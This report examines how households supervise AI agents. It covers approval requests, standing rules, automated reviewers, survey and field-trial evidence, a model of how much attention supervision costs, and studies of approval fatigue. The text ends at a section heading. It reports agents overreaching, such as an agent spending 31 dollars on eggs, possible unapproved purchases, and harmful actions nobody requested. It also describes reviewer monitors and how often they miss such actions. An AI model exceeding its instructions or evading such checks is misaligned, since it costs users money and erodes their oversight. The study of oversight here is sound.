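# Supervising a household AI agent: how much people will do, and when the agent should ask

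## What supervising a household AI agent involves

A personal agent is an AI system that takes actions for a person in accounts, apps and shops. It can suggest a week of dinners, as a chatbot can, and then fill the basket, choose a delivery slot and pay. Some families already delegate a lot to agents. The Axios article *AI moves into family life* describes Jesse Genet, a former start-up chief executive with a blended family of seven children, whose agents shop for groceries, help run the homeschooling schedule and handle legal and financial paperwork. She is not typical. Axios also reports a hospital's survey in which 81% of parents had used AI to help with parenting tasks, but that category is far broader than giving an agent the family's payment card.

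Much of an agent's work, such as comparing prices or reading a timetable, needs no watching. Supervision matters for consequential actions, which are those that spend money, send or publish something, delete something, reveal private information or commit someone's time. An approval point is where the agent stops until a person says yes, no or something else, and the message the person sees there is an approval request. Every request takes the person time and effort, including the time to return to what they were doing.

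### What four current agents do, and when they ask

ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's product for long tasks, replaced an earlier agent mode that OpenAI has withdrawn, according to the company's page *ChatGPT agent*. Its cloud browser runs on a remote computer and keeps working after the user closes the laptop. In *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, OpenAI suggests errands such as checking restaurant availability, comparing utility plans and preparing an appointment at the motor-vehicle office. By default, ChatGPT asks before it opens a website that is new to it. Even after the user allows a site, ChatGPT is supposed to ask again, in the chat, before an action that is hard to reverse or that creates a financial, legal or other commitment, such as a booking or a payment. MacStories described the same two layers of permission in *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature*, after trying the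 browser in August 2026.

Google's Gemini Spark works across Gmail, Calendar and Google's other services, on request or on a schedule, and can also browse the web. It is not yet available in the United Kingdom, Switzerland, Nigeria or the European Economic Area. When Google presented it in May, Android Authority's examples included household uses such as scanning card statements for forgotten subscriptions and tracking school emails and deadlines. Google writes in *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks & workflows in Gemini Apps* that it designed Gemini to ask before it sends communications, modifies the user's data, makes a purchase or submits a web form. Spark also asks before every task that involves browsing, and hands the browser to the user when a site requires a password or payment details.

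Google acknowledges that these stops may fail. Before the launch, Android Authority saw an onboarding screen for Spark warning that the agent could sometimes buy things without asking. Google's *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps*, which covers a related feature that operates Android apps, lists an unconfirmed order among the possible mishaps. A household should therefore treat a promised confirmation as likely but not certain.

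Amazon's Alexa for Shopping has a narrower scope and works mostly within the customer's own Amazon account. An update in October 2026 raised the number of kinds of task it can do to more than 100, including skipping a subscription delivery, following up on a refund and changing where the courier leaves a parcel, according to Sood (2026), in *Alexa can now manage your Amazon billing complaints, subscription changes, and more*. Customers whom Amazon has invited can also text it to reorder something, and it buys after they approve, as Tom's Guide reported in *Amazon's new text-to-shop feature arrives ahead of the holidays*. With its Auto Buy feature, the customer instead names a product and a price, and the agent places the order whenever the price falls that far. Modern Retail, in *Amazon's shopping bot Rufus can now automatically buy products for you*, tested the feature when the assistant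 was still called Rufus and found that the customer ticks a box to confirm the terms. The customer gives no other approval, even though the purchase may come weeks later, and the order uses the default card and address.

Anthropic's Claude has moved furthest from asking people for approval. On October 22, 2026, in an update to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic announced that most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans would use automated review by default for new sessions starting the following week. A software check allows safe actions and blocks risky ones, so people aren't asked to approve routine actions. Some limits are separate from that check. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, as it stood at the end of August, required explicit permission in every mode before Claude granted an authorisation or entered potentially sensitive information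 into a website. It also barred Claude altogether from creating accounts, permanently deleting data and making purchases, so a parent who used Claude to find groceries would still have to check out themselves.

The four companies broadly agree that an agent should stop for the user's approval when a task involves money, messages, deletions or personal data, but they disagree about how many other actions need it. A single restaurant booking through ChatGPT's cloud browser could involve separate requests to open the site, sign in and confirm the table, while Auto Buy needs only one tick, given in advance of the purchase.

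### Six ways to supervise

Approval requests are only one way for a person to keep control. The six below differ mainly in when they call on the person.

| Way to supervise | When the person acts | What it demands |
|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | Just before every consequential action | An interruption and a fresh judgement each time |
| Plan approval | Once, before the work starts | Reading the whole intended course and picturing where it could go wrong |
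| Standing rules | In advance, for a class of actions | Foresight, and upkeep as circumstances change |
| Automated reviewer | Only when the reviewer blocks something and the agent asks | Trust in a check that mostly runs out of sight |
| Undo window | After the action, before a deadline | Noticing the mistake in time |
| Report afterwards | Whenever the person chooses to read | Reading a record, then repairing what went wrong |

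Approving each action is the familiar form of supervision. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveyed 21 agent products in April 2026, with coding tools prominent among them, and found this form in 15. The paper rates it as giving strong protection but requiring the most effort, and notes that one coding job can trigger dozens of requests. The protection depends on somebody reading the requests, and people read less carefully as requests multiply. In the strictest version, the person takes the last step themselves, as when Gemini, working in an Android app, hands back control for the final payment.

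With plan approval, the user makes one decision about the agent's whole plan instead of many about individual steps. In the older version of Claude's browser side panel, Claude lists the websites it means to use and the approach it will follow. Once the user approves, it keeps to that plan and asks again only for extra sites or sensitive steps. The newer side panel has dropped the plan. That may be a loss, because users seem to engage with plans. Anthropic reports that people using Claude Code, its tool for programmers, reject 39% of the plans they see and only 3% of individual permission requests. Anthropic takes the gap as a sign of closer scrutiny. It could equally mean that a plan contains more to disagree with, and a programmer who sends back a plan may simply want a different design. A family's plan for half-term travel would offer as much to disagree with, but these figures come from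 programming, not household tasks. A plan also can't show problems that come up partway through, such as a hotel turning out to be full.

A standing rule is a decision made in advance for a class of actions: allow, ask or never. OpenAI offers a ready-made ladder of them for email, calendars and other connected apps. As OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* sets out, a user may see up to four options:

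- always ask, even before reading
- allow reading, but ask before any change
- allow low-risk actions as well
- allow everything the app supports

OpenAI's examples of actions that may need additional review include sending a message, editing a record, making a purchase and sharing health or financial information. Nearly all of these are consequential actions in the sense used here, so the low-risk setting probably removes few of the requests that matter to a family. Auto Buy's rule is much tighter because it fixes the item and the price. But someone has to think of a tight rule first, and Wang and colleagues argue that no user can list every permission a task will need before it begins, because new sub-tasks come up along the way.

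An automated reviewer is a model that checks each proposed action in place of a person and either allows or blocks it. In April, Wang and colleagues found that none of the 21 products they surveyed relied on a model to check actions against the user's intent. Their survey is already dated, because Claude Code now uses a reviewer to check each step for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own working environment. When the reviewer blocks an action, Claude tries a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software returns to manual approval. Such a check can catch an attempt to send private files to a stranger, but it has much less information for detecting that the agent is ordering the wrong size of school shoes. In its browser guide, Anthropic advises users to watch closely, or return to manual approval, when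 the agent handles money, important files or messages sent in their name, which make up a large part of a household agent's work.

With an undo window, the agent acts first and the person then has a set period to cancel with little or no penalty. ConsumerAffairs reports that Auto Buy combines its price rule with a 24-hour undo window. Undoing an action takes more work with Google's Spark, whose confirmation message links to the relevant calendar or mailbox, where the user fixes the mistake by hand. That works for a misplaced dentist appointment but does little for an email that a teacher has already read.

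Reading a report afterwards is the least demanding duty, since the person chooses when to do it. Spark keeps a panel for each task that lists the steps it has completed and the files it has read or changed. A report comes too late to prevent the actions it describes, but the reader can then tighten a rule or cancel a schedule to prevent a repeat.

### Two reasons to ask

An agent may stop to ask a question because the action could do damage or because it does not know what the person wants. Products show both kinds of question in the same dialog box with the same buttons, but the two kinds need different treatment.

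Suppose an electricity bill arrives with new bank details. Whether it is safe to pay does not depend on anyone's taste. A rule against paying new accounts, an automated reviewer or a call to the supplier could settle the question. If the agent is competent, the answer to most questions about safety will be yes, so people will find them dull and can easily approve without checking.

Suppose the agent can book the 7:10 train or a cheaper one at 9:40. Neither is dangerous, but the right choice depends on whether the children will get up, which only the family knows. Wang and colleagues call such ambiguities irreducible because even a more capable model would lack the information the user has. They cite experiments by Vijayvargiya and colleagues in which agents that could ask for clarification succeeded up to 74% more often than agents that could not. The figure counts finished tasks and excludes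 the burden on the people answering, but it still supports asking about preferences even where nothing can go badly wrong. The agent can also reuse answers about preferences. Once a parent says "organic milk, always", the agent does not need to ask again on later shops, whereas approval of one payment reveals little about whether the parent would approve the next.

In a home, the person who answers the agent's question may not be the person affected by the answer. For example, one adult can approve a Saturday appointment that ruins the other's plans, and no safety check would flag it.

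Some mistakes involve both reasons. AARP, the American association for older people, recalls that Operator, an early OpenAI agent, spent 31 dollars on a dozen eggs for a Washington Post columnist. This was overreach, meaning that the agent did more than it was asked to do. If it had asked before checkout, it would have avoided an unwanted charge and learned how much its user was willing to pay for eggs.

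### The example household

This estimate of supervision uses a hypothetical household, with figures assumed for the arithmetic rather than drawn from real families. Two working adults with two children use an agent for groceries, bills, the calendar, school mail and travel. The agent proposes 42 consequential actions a week, or 6 a day, such as placing an order, paying a bill, replying to the class teacher or moving a swimming lesson. Each separate request takes an adult 1 minute to switch from another task and back, plus 30 seconds to read. The adults' time is worth 30 dollars an hour.

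If the agent asks about every action separately, the weekly attention cost is

$$T = n(s + r) = 42 \times (1 + 0.5) = 63 \text{ minutes},$$

where *n* is the number of requests, *s* the switching time and *r* the reading time, both in minutes. At 30 dollars an hour that comes to 31.50 dollars a week, or 75 cents a request. Over a year it is nearly 55 hours and about 1,640 dollars. Switching accounts for 42 of the 63 minutes, so a shorter message saves less than a message that never interrupts anybody.

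The sum assumes one request per action, which is fewer than current products make. If 14 of the 42 actions needed a second request, for access to a new website or for a sign-in, the week's total would rise to 84 minutes. The sum also values every minute equally, but a request may cost a parent almost nothing while they wait at the school gate and much more than 75 cents during a work call.

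## Estimating how much supervision a household will give

The example household would have to answer 42 approval requests a week. There appears to be no published figure for how many requests a real household will tolerate before its members ignore them or turn them off. Less direct evidence comes from several companies' surveys of which purchases consumers would leave to an agent, Anthropic's count of how many programmers switch its requests off, and research on how often residents checked on simple agents that managed their electricity. Survey answers can differ from what people keep doing, since respondents don't have to live with the agent afterwards.

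### What people say they would delegate

The most permissive figure comes from Croud, a media and data agency. In its nationally representative survey of more than 2,000 US consumers, reported by ConsumerAffairs, 69% would let AI buy something for them without asking them to approve the transaction. That figure includes anyone who would leave even one purchase to the agent. Croud commissioned the survey itself, and its press release gave neither detailed field dates nor a margin of error. Three quarters of respondents would use instant checkout by AI in at least one product category, but only half were comfortable with AI buying in three or more. They trusted AI most with groceries and household essentials.

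Accenture, the consulting firm, found a far smaller number. *Are we finally starting to trust agents?* (Hale, 2026) reports that one in 10 consumers already trust AI agents to complete transactions without their approval. The headline figure from the same research was that 74% trust a personal agent more than their best friend, but that general trust evidently doesn't extend to purchases made without approval.

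Croud's 69% and Accenture's 10% can both be right. Croud counted people who would allow some purchase, while Accenture counted people who trust agents now, and the wording Hale gives sets no limit on what the agent buys or spends. Someone who would let an agent reorder nappies, or who is happy with Amazon's Auto Buy, but wants to check every other order belongs in Croud's 69% but not in Accenture's 10%.

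PYMNTS Intelligence's *From Assistive to Agentic AI* also reports a figure of 69%, which is easy to confuse with Croud's. PYMNTS, which covers the payments industry, surveyed 2,299 US adults between November 10 and December 10, 2025, about an assistant that watches purchases and schedules over time, notices a need before the person mentions it and then acts from start to finish. For groceries and meal planning, 69% were interested in such an assistant, which is a weaker commitment than letting it pay unasked. Interest was 66% for bills and lowest for school and parenting tasks, at 54%, though a sample of all adults includes many people with no child at school. Among those who were interested, 49% would delegate both routine purchases and large ones that need research. Respondents also trusted an agent more if they could approve actions beforehand, reverse them or call in a human, so many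 of them were picturing an agent they would still supervise.

Parents may be more willing than other people to let AI buy things without supervision. Zeta Global, a marketing technology company, surveyed people who already use AI to shop. The Russian trade site Sostav reports that 43% of the parents surveyed would let AI buy on its own within a preset budget, compared with 27% of respondents without children. For automatic orders of household essentials, the shares were 43% and 31%. Sostav gives no sample size, so it is hard to know how reliable these differences are. Most of the parents did not agree to unsupervised buying even with a spending cap, although they already used AI to shop. Webster (2026), in *Who Really Wants an AI Personal Assistant?*, uses PYMNTS data to argue that people hand over control gradually, and that experience with AI and pressure predict who is ready first. The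 parents in Zeta's survey fit that description if pressure includes a shortage of time.

All of these companies have a commercial interest in agents that buy things. Independent polling is scarcer and less encouraging. The National Law Review cites a Pew Research Center finding that 51% of Americans had avoided AI chatbots, with privacy a leading reason, and mentions other surveys suggesting that people are reluctant to let agents read email, move money or shop independently. Avoiding a chatbot is different from refusing to let an agent pay, so we can't use Pew's figure to decide whether 10% or 69% is more accurate for shopping. But because many people avoid AI, the families who adopt an agent will be self-selected and probably more willing to delegate than their neighbours.

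The commercial surveys share a more basic limitation. They covered what people would let an agent do unsupervised, which helps a designer choose which approval requests to remove, but they didn't measure how many of the remaining requests people would answer carefully, or for how many months. Croud did find that 39% of people who use AI check its recommendations against at least four other sources before buying. Some shoppers evidently do a lot of checking before any approval request arrives, and a request at checkout adds to that work.

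### What programmers do when they can turn requests off

Anthropic's data on Claude Code record what users did rather than what they intended to do. Anthropic published the figures in August 2026 to support its move to automated review, so it had a reason to present manual approval as a burden. By its count, 62% of users had either used a mode that skips all permission requests or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which are typed instructions that the computer carries out directly. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests already off.

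As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had also written a standing rule that let some shell commands run without a request, and the share was rising by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic counts 5% who allowed any shell command, plus another 43% whose rules had nearly the same effect, for instance by allowing anything written in the programming language Python. It is unclear from Anthropic's wording whether those are percentages of all users or only of users who wrote rules, but either way, many of the people who wrote rules ended up turning off nearly all requests for shell commands.

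The 62% includes users who clicked "don't ask again" only once, even if they read every other request closely. The 25% is a share of sessions, so a programmer who starts ten sessions a day counts for more than one who starts a single session. Still, Anthropic reports that Gusto, a business customer, adopted automated review because the constant requests were pushing its engineers to bypass the checks. Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers also indicates that leaving the requests on doesn't guarantee that anyone reads them.

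Parents differ from programmers in ways that could make them either more or less willing to supervise an agent. Several differences should make programmers quicker to turn requests off. A programmer may face dozens or even hundreds of requests a day, according to Anthropic, compared with six in the example household. Programmers are often at the screen waiting for the work, so every request delays them. They also know where the settings are, and they can usually restore an earlier version of a file, whereas a family can't recall an email that the teacher has read.

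On the other hand, programmers are paid to look after their code and can generally understand the command in front of them. A parent answers requests unpaid, perhaps while cooking, and may have no idea whether a school form really requires the child's medical details. A parent who can't find the right setting might approve everything or abandon the agent, and figures like Anthropic's wouldn't capture either reaction. We therefore shouldn't predict that 62% of families will do what these programmers did, but a company that turns on approval requests by default still can't assume that its customers will leave them on.

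### Agents in British homes

The closest evidence from homes is about ten years old and concerns electricity. Researchers at the University of Southampton and their colleagues placed simple agents in British homes and logged what the residents did. The agents predate today's language models, and each had one narrow job. But the agents' choices affected real money, because the researchers gave each participant an electricity budget and let them keep whatever was left at the end.

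In *Doing the Laundry with Agents*, Costanza, Fischer and colleagues studied ten households for at least a month. Residents booked a time to run the washing machine, and the agent charged a simulated battery beforehand when electricity was cheap. Residents opened the booking site every two to three days on average, although some did so almost daily and others only once in ten days. They made 155 bookings in total.

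If the price of a booked wash rose too far, the agent sent a text message suggesting a cheaper time. Residents could accept some of these suggestions by replying "GO", but nobody ever did. One student explained that he wanted to see for himself which slot was cheaper, though he thought he would have left it to the planner if he had used the system for longer. Replying took almost no effort, but it didn't give him what he needed to judge the proposal, so he preferred to use the calendar, even though it was slower.

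The agent also suited some households better than others. Students enjoyed the structure, and a couple who already planned their washing adapted to it easily. Jane, who did the laundry for her husband and daughter, said it created more work because, with a family, she couldn't plan exactly when she would need to wash. A man with irregular working hours also struggled. These are single cases, but the example household is more like Jane's than the students'.

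Alan, Costanza and colleagues (2014), in *A Field Study of Human-Agent Interaction for Electricity Tariff Switching*, tested something closer to an approval request. For 14 days, ten volunteers in Southampton, half of them from the university, used an agent that predicted which electricity tariff would be cheapest for them the next day. They could choose among three settings:

- the agent suggests a switch by text message and waits for a "yes"
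- the agent switches by itself and sends a text message to say so
- the agent switches by itself and sends no notice

All participants started on the setting that requires their approval before the agent switches. Five moved to the setting where the agent switches and then informs them, and two of the five later went back. No one chose to let the agent switch without notice. Participants received 15 suggestions in total while on the approval setting and accepted 10. They visited the agent's website every 2.2 days on average, and everyone liked the daily text report on the previous day's cost.

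Participants varied widely in how much they supervised the agent. They corrected its forecast of their electricity use 26 times, and two people made 18 of those corrections. Another two never corrected a forecast, chose a tariff themselves or changed the autonomy setting. An average would describe none of these four people well, and a family could easily include someone of each kind.

The team later ran a revised version for six weeks with 12 people. Eight kept the setting in which the agent asks, four switched to the one in which it acts and informs them, and again nobody chose the silent setting. Visits to the website dropped sharply after the first week, but every participant kept up some regular contact until the end. Six weeks is still short compared with the years a family might keep an agent.

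Heating needed more attention than tariffs. Alan, Shann and colleagues (2016), in *It is too Hot*, gave 30 households a thermostat that responded to changing electricity prices, and logged its use for four weeks. In one design, residents set the temperature for each price level by hand. Two others learned from residents' adjustments. Changes to temperatures and schedules and uses of a "boost" button add up to roughly 14 to 19 actions per home per week, depending on the design. Homes varied so much that the standard deviation exceeded the mean for several of these counts. The researchers found no significant difference between the designs, so learning did not measurably reduce how much residents intervened. Some residents stopped adjusting once they found settings that suited them, while people with irregular days kept changing the schedule.

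Converted to weekly rates, the trials compare with the example household as follows.

| Agent | Homes and duration | Average activity per home in a week |
|---|---|---|
| Laundry | 10 homes, at least a month | 1 or 2 bookings, about 3 visits to the site |
| Electricity tariff | 10 participants, 14 days | Fewer than 1 suggestion to answer, about 3 visits to the site, 7 text reports |
| Heating | 30 homes, four weeks | 14 to 19 adjustments |
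| Example household | Hypothetical | 42 approval requests |

No trial asked people to make close to 42 decisions a week at the agent's prompting. The heating figure is the closest, but those residents acted when they felt cold or were about to go out, and a tap on a tablet gave them what they wanted, whereas an approval request arrives when the agent needs something. Participants had also volunteered and knew researchers were logging their use, which probably made them more attentive than ordinary customers.

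The trials are more informative about the kind of supervision people prefer. The tariff participants either readily gave up approving each switch or kept approving when there was little to approve, but they all wanted to know what the agent had done. Jensen, Kjeldskov and Skov found a similar tension between convenience and control in a long-term study of eight households with automated heat pumps. Shifting electricity use brought price savings of 6.8% to 16.9%, but the system's design conflicted with how residents used their heating.

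### When people want to be asked

A laboratory study helps explain why one person can want to be asked for permission in one situation and resent it in another. In *Exploring the Design Space of User-System Communication for Smart-home Routine Assistants* (Chiang, Chou and colleagues, 2020), 20 people aged 20 to 33 each acted out 12 short scenes, such as waking up and wanting the light on, in a laboratory in Taiwan that looked like a living room. The researchers operated the lights, fan, television and air conditioner themselves to simulate a system that predicted what the participant wanted. In some scenes the system asked permission, in others it only announced what it had done, and in others it gave no notice.

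Participants generally disliked actions without notice, as the tariff users had. Whether they preferred a request or an announcement depended mainly on how likely the system was to be wrong. Most wanted it to go ahead when it was confident and ask when it wasn't, and some found it redundant for a confident system to ask. They also preferred it to ask if they knew it was still learning a habit. The consequences of an error mattered too. One participant wanted the system to ask before turning on the gas, but didn't mind it turning on a light by mistake if he was passing the switch anyway.

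Other reasons had little to do with accuracy. One person found it disrespectful when the television came on unasked, even though he might have wanted it on. Another was happy for the system to take over at the weekend, when she wanted to relax. A third would want the system to ask first if children were in the room, since the television might distract them from reading if it suddenly came on. An agent can't infer these preferences from an action's price or the chance of error alone.

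The time people had available also affected how much effort they would put in. Many participants who felt short of time wanted to correct the system later, and one preferred to give all the feedback at once. Eleven people discussed how quickly the system should learn, and nine of them expected it to know their patterns well within a week. A household might therefore accept frequent requests during the first week but lose patience if they continued at the same rate in the second.

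The participants in Chiang and colleagues' study were young adults who spent about 90 minutes in someone else's living room. They could say how a single request felt, but they didn't experience hundreds of them. The study therefore provides good evidence on the reasons people give for wanting a say, but no evidence on how long they would keep answering requests.

### A weekly attention budget

None of this evidence gives a maximum number of requests, but a household can compare the time that supervision takes with the time the agent saves. The example household's agent is assumed, like the other figures in the example, to save 150 minutes a week on ordering, paying, replying and booking. The 42 separate requests take 63 minutes, or 42% of that saving, which leaves a net gain of 87 minutes.

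In general, the weekly net gain in minutes is

$$G = S - n(s + r),$$

where *S* is the time the agent saves before supervision and *n*(*s* + *r*) is the weekly attention cost, as before. The household breaks even when *G* is zero, which happens at

$$n^* = \frac{S}{s + r} = \frac{150}{1.5} = 100 \text{ requests a week.}$$

Each request therefore uses up 1% of the saving. The table shows the formula's results for several request counts, including 56, the total if 14 of the 42 actions need a second approval.

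| Requests a week | Minutes spent | Share of the saving | Net gain in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 150 | 100% | 0 |
| 56 | 84 | 56% | 66 |
| 42 | 63 | 42% | 87 |
| 21 | 31.5 | 21% | 118.5 |
| 14 | 21 | 14% | 129 |

Halving the requests from 42 to 21 saves the household 31.5 minutes a week, which raises its net gain by 36%. Halving the reading time of all 42 would save only 10.5 minutes. This calculation assumes that the agent makes no more mistakes when it asks less often. That may be true if it stops asking about the weekly milk order, but it may be badly wrong if it stops asking about unfamiliar payees. A full account would also count the losses that each request prevents.

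The result depends heavily on how much time the agent saves. If it saved only 60 minutes a week, the break-even point would fall to 40 requests, and a household that answered 42 would spend three minutes more than if it had done everything itself. A household that answered 21 would still save 28.5 minutes. An agent that only reorders a few staples saves less time than one that plans a holiday, so it can ask far fewer questions before the household loses time.

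Few families would go on until they reached the break-even point. The requests interrupt other things all through the week, and turning them off may take a single click. A more realistic limit is the share of the saving that a family is prepared to spend on supervision. If that share is *f*, the most requests it will accept is

$$n_{\max} = \frac{fS}{s + r}.$$

With *f* at 20%, the example household would accept 20 requests a week, or about three a day. Nobody has measured *f* for a personal agent, but two other figures suggest that this limit is not absurdly low. The heating trial recorded 14 to 19 adjustments a week, most of which probably took less time than reading a request. Alan and colleagues cite a US Department of Energy report that consumers typically spend at most two hours a year optimising their energy settings. If the example household spent that long on each of the agent's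 five areas of work, it would supervise for ten hours a year. At 1.5 minutes per request, that is enough for 400 requests a year, or about eight a week.

A reasonable starting guess is therefore between eight and 20 requests a week for the whole household, well below the 42 that arise when the agent asks about everything. The range is based on old trials and an assumed saving, and the uneven behaviour in those trials suggests that some families will fall far above or below it.

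The household total can also hide an unfair split. Suppose two adults share the 150 saved minutes equally, but one of them answers every request. At 42 requests a week, that adult gains 12 minutes and the other 75. At 56 requests, the adult who answers loses nine minutes a week and has good reason to turn the requests off, even though the household still saves more than an hour overall.

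## What happens to attention as approval requests multiply

A household that leaves its approval requests on may still stop reading them. Approval fatigue is the decline in scrutiny as a person answers many requests that are nearly all harmless. One way to measure it is by the catch rate (*q*), the share of wrong or harmful proposals that a reviewer stops. A parent who stops three of the agent's four wrong orders has a catch rate of 75%, whatever they do with the correct ones. Measuring *q* is harder than counting approvals because somebody has to know which proposals were wrong. A product's logs only record which button people pressed.

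### The experiment with 1,053 testers

When Anthropic announced its move to automated review in August 2026, it also published a direct measurement of the catch rate. It had hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approval did no harm, because only the text had changed.

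The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), and the automated reviewer stopped 937 of them (89%). The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the automated reviewer's stayed flat.

Anthropic also reports that the reviewer blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers blocked 6 that the reviewer allowed. By subtraction, both blocked 137 and both allowed 110. So the reviewer missed 116 commands, and the testers caught 6 of them, or about 5%. The testers did worse on the commands the reviewer model missed than on the ones it blocked.

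The fall from 17% to 5% is what we would expect from approval fatigue, but the initial 17% is more surprising. Testers who had answered few requests still approved about 83% of the dangerous commands, so fatigue within the session can't explain most of the misses. Some testers may not have recognised the danger, and others may have assumed nothing in a test environment could matter. They may also have been used to clicking through requests in their ordinary work.

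The experiment has several limits. Anthropic ran it to support a change to its own product. The testers had no files or money of their own at risk, whereas a parent who approves a wrong 400-dollar order has to pay for it or return it. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the result could mean that a careful minority would catch nearly every such command or that every tester would catch about one in seven. The difference matters a lot to a family, which relies on one or two particular people. Anthropic also doesn't report how many testers saw the command late in a session or whether it assigned the command's position at random. If the position wasn't random, the testers who got through 50 requests may have been faster clickers from the start.

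Anthropic's data from real work show a similar pattern. Among sessions its safety systems flagged between May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with automated review. These users had something to lose, but they had also chosen how to supervise the agent. In addition, a model graded the harm, and flagged sessions aren't typical. The comparison is therefore weaker evidence of what causes the difference than the experiment is.

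The software developer Simon Willison, who has long warned about the security of coding agents, wrote the day after the announcement that he found the case against constant approvals convincing. He also pointed out that the automated reviewer still let 11% of the commands through. In an earlier test, the reviewer missed 17% of 52 real cases of overreach by the agent, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The same article says automated review is arguably a step backwards for someone who checks every action carefully. The 1,053 testers evidently weren't doing that, so their result doesn't show how well a careful person would have done.

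### Why a high approval rate doesn't prove inattention

Claude Code users approve 97% of individual permission requests, and Anthropic treats this as a sign that many of them click without reading. That may well be true, but the figure can't prove it, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if only 3% deserved a "no".

The rejection rate, *R*, depends on three quantities:

$$R = bq + (1 - b)f,$$

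where *b* is the share of proposals that are wrong or harmful, *q* is the catch rate and *f* is the share of harmless proposals that the person rejects anyway. Very different reviewers can produce the same 3%.

| Reviewer | Wrong proposals (*b*) | Catch rate (*q*) | Harmless proposals rejected (*f*) | Rejection rate (*R*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 3% | 100% | 0% | 3% |
| Inattentive | 20% | 15% | 0% | 3% |
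| Says "no" at random | 1% | 3% | 3% | 3% |

If the agent in the example household got one of its 42 weekly proposals wrong, a parent who checked carefully and caught the mistake would approve 41 of them, or 98%. A parent who approved everything without reading would approve all 42.

Similarly, the 39% rejection rate for plans could reflect a higher *q* or a higher *b*. But it does show that Claude Code's users are willing to refuse the agent, so a general reluctance to say no doesn't explain why they approve nearly every command.

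Changes in the approval rate over time are just as ambiguous. In its earlier article, Anthropic reported a rate of 93%. If the two figures cover comparable users, the rise to 97% could mean that people had become less careful or that the agent had improved. Distinguishing between these explanations requires showing people proposals already known to be wrong, as in the experiment with the testers.

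### Repeated warnings fade

Research from other fields suggests three reasons why people would miss a bad request among many good ones. The simplest is habituation, which means that people respond less to something they have seen many times. The brain compares a new warning with its memory of earlier ones, and if they match, the person gives it less attention without deciding to.

*Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) tested how attention to repeated warnings changes over days and weeks, whereas earlier studies had packed many warnings into one laboratory session. In the first experiment, 15 people lay in a brain scanner for about half an hour on each of five consecutive days and looked at 260 images a day, most of them computer warnings. Activity in the brain's visual areas fell as people saw the same warnings again. Their eyes rested on an average of 9.1 points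 per image on the first day and 7.35 on the fifth. Attention recovered overnight, but not enough to cancel the decline.

In the second experiment, 102 students used their own phones to visit an app store that the researchers had built. Each weekday for three weeks, they installed and ranked three apps from a new category. Before each installation, a warning listed the permissions the app requested. Four permissions were off limits, including charging purchases to the student's credit card and deleting their photos. The students had passed a quiz on these four and had been told they might lose course credit if they reviewed too many apps that requested them.

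At the start, students rejected 87% of the apps with a forbidden permission. After three weeks, those who always saw the same warning design rejected only 55%. They had seen fewer than five warnings a day on average. Those whose warnings kept changing in appearance still rejected 76%.

Familiarity with the warning's appearance probably accounts for a large part of the fall. Students in both groups might have become lazier over the weeks, since rejecting an app meant finding another one, or might have concluded that the apps were harmless because nothing bad had happened. But the fall was much smaller in the group with changing warnings. The students hadn't forgotten what mattered, either. In a survey at the end, they rated their concern about the forbidden permissions at 6 out of 7 on average.

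### Rare errors are easy to miss

Habituation can't fully explain why so many of Anthropic's testers missed the dangerous command, because most missed it even early in a session. The command's rarity may also have contributed. About a third of the students' warnings contained a forbidden permission, so the students had regular practice in finding one, while each of Anthropic's testers had to find a single planted command among many ordinary requests.

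Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, studied this effect with an artificial version of baggage screening. People looked for a tool among overlapping photographs of objects, and the researchers varied how often a tool was present. People missed four times as large a share of the tools when 1% of images contained one as when 50% did, according to a later account in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. One reason is that people who rarely find anything stop looking sooner. They also demand stronger evidence before they report a target, and they can press "absent" out of habit before they have finished looking. An approval button that is almost always the right one to press could encourage the same habit.

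Higher stakes don't remove the effect. Over nine months, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 100 mammograms with known diagnoses, half of them showing cancer, to a hospital's ordinary screening work. They added them slowly enough that only about 1% of all the cases the radiologists read had cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. When six of the 14 radiologists later read the same 100 cases in one sitting, with cancer in half of them, they missed 12%. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in ordinary work were found by all six readers in the later session.

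The two conditions differed in more than rarity, since one was real clinical work and the other was obviously a test. But as Evans and colleagues argue, that difference should have made the radiologists more careful in the clinic, where they believed the patients were real. These specialists had five to 30 years of experience, so we shouldn't expect a parent to avoid the problem by trying harder.

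*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several failed attempts to reduce the effect, such as making people wait before they respond and showing them which parts of an image they haven't looked at yet. In the paper's own experiments, mixing in known targets, with feedback, did help, provided that those targets resembled the real ones.

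As a household's agent improves, its remaining mistakes become harder to catch, but fewer get through overall. At the radiologists' miss rates, six errors would get through in 100 proposals if 50 were wrong, and 0.3 on average if one was wrong. But each request also stops far fewer errors on average. If 1% of proposals are wrong and the parent catches 70% of those, it takes about 143 requests to stop one error, which is more than three weeks' worth in the example household. At the testers' catch rate of 13.6%, it would take about 735 requests, or more than 17 weeks' worth.

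A wrong price in a request may be easier for the parent to spot than a tumour in an image, because the price appears in plain figures, while a tumour can be faint and surrounded by dense tissue. The parent still has to look at the figures and compare them with what they expected, and people tend to skip this step when they expect to find nothing.

### Irrelevant alerts discourage people from heeding the rest

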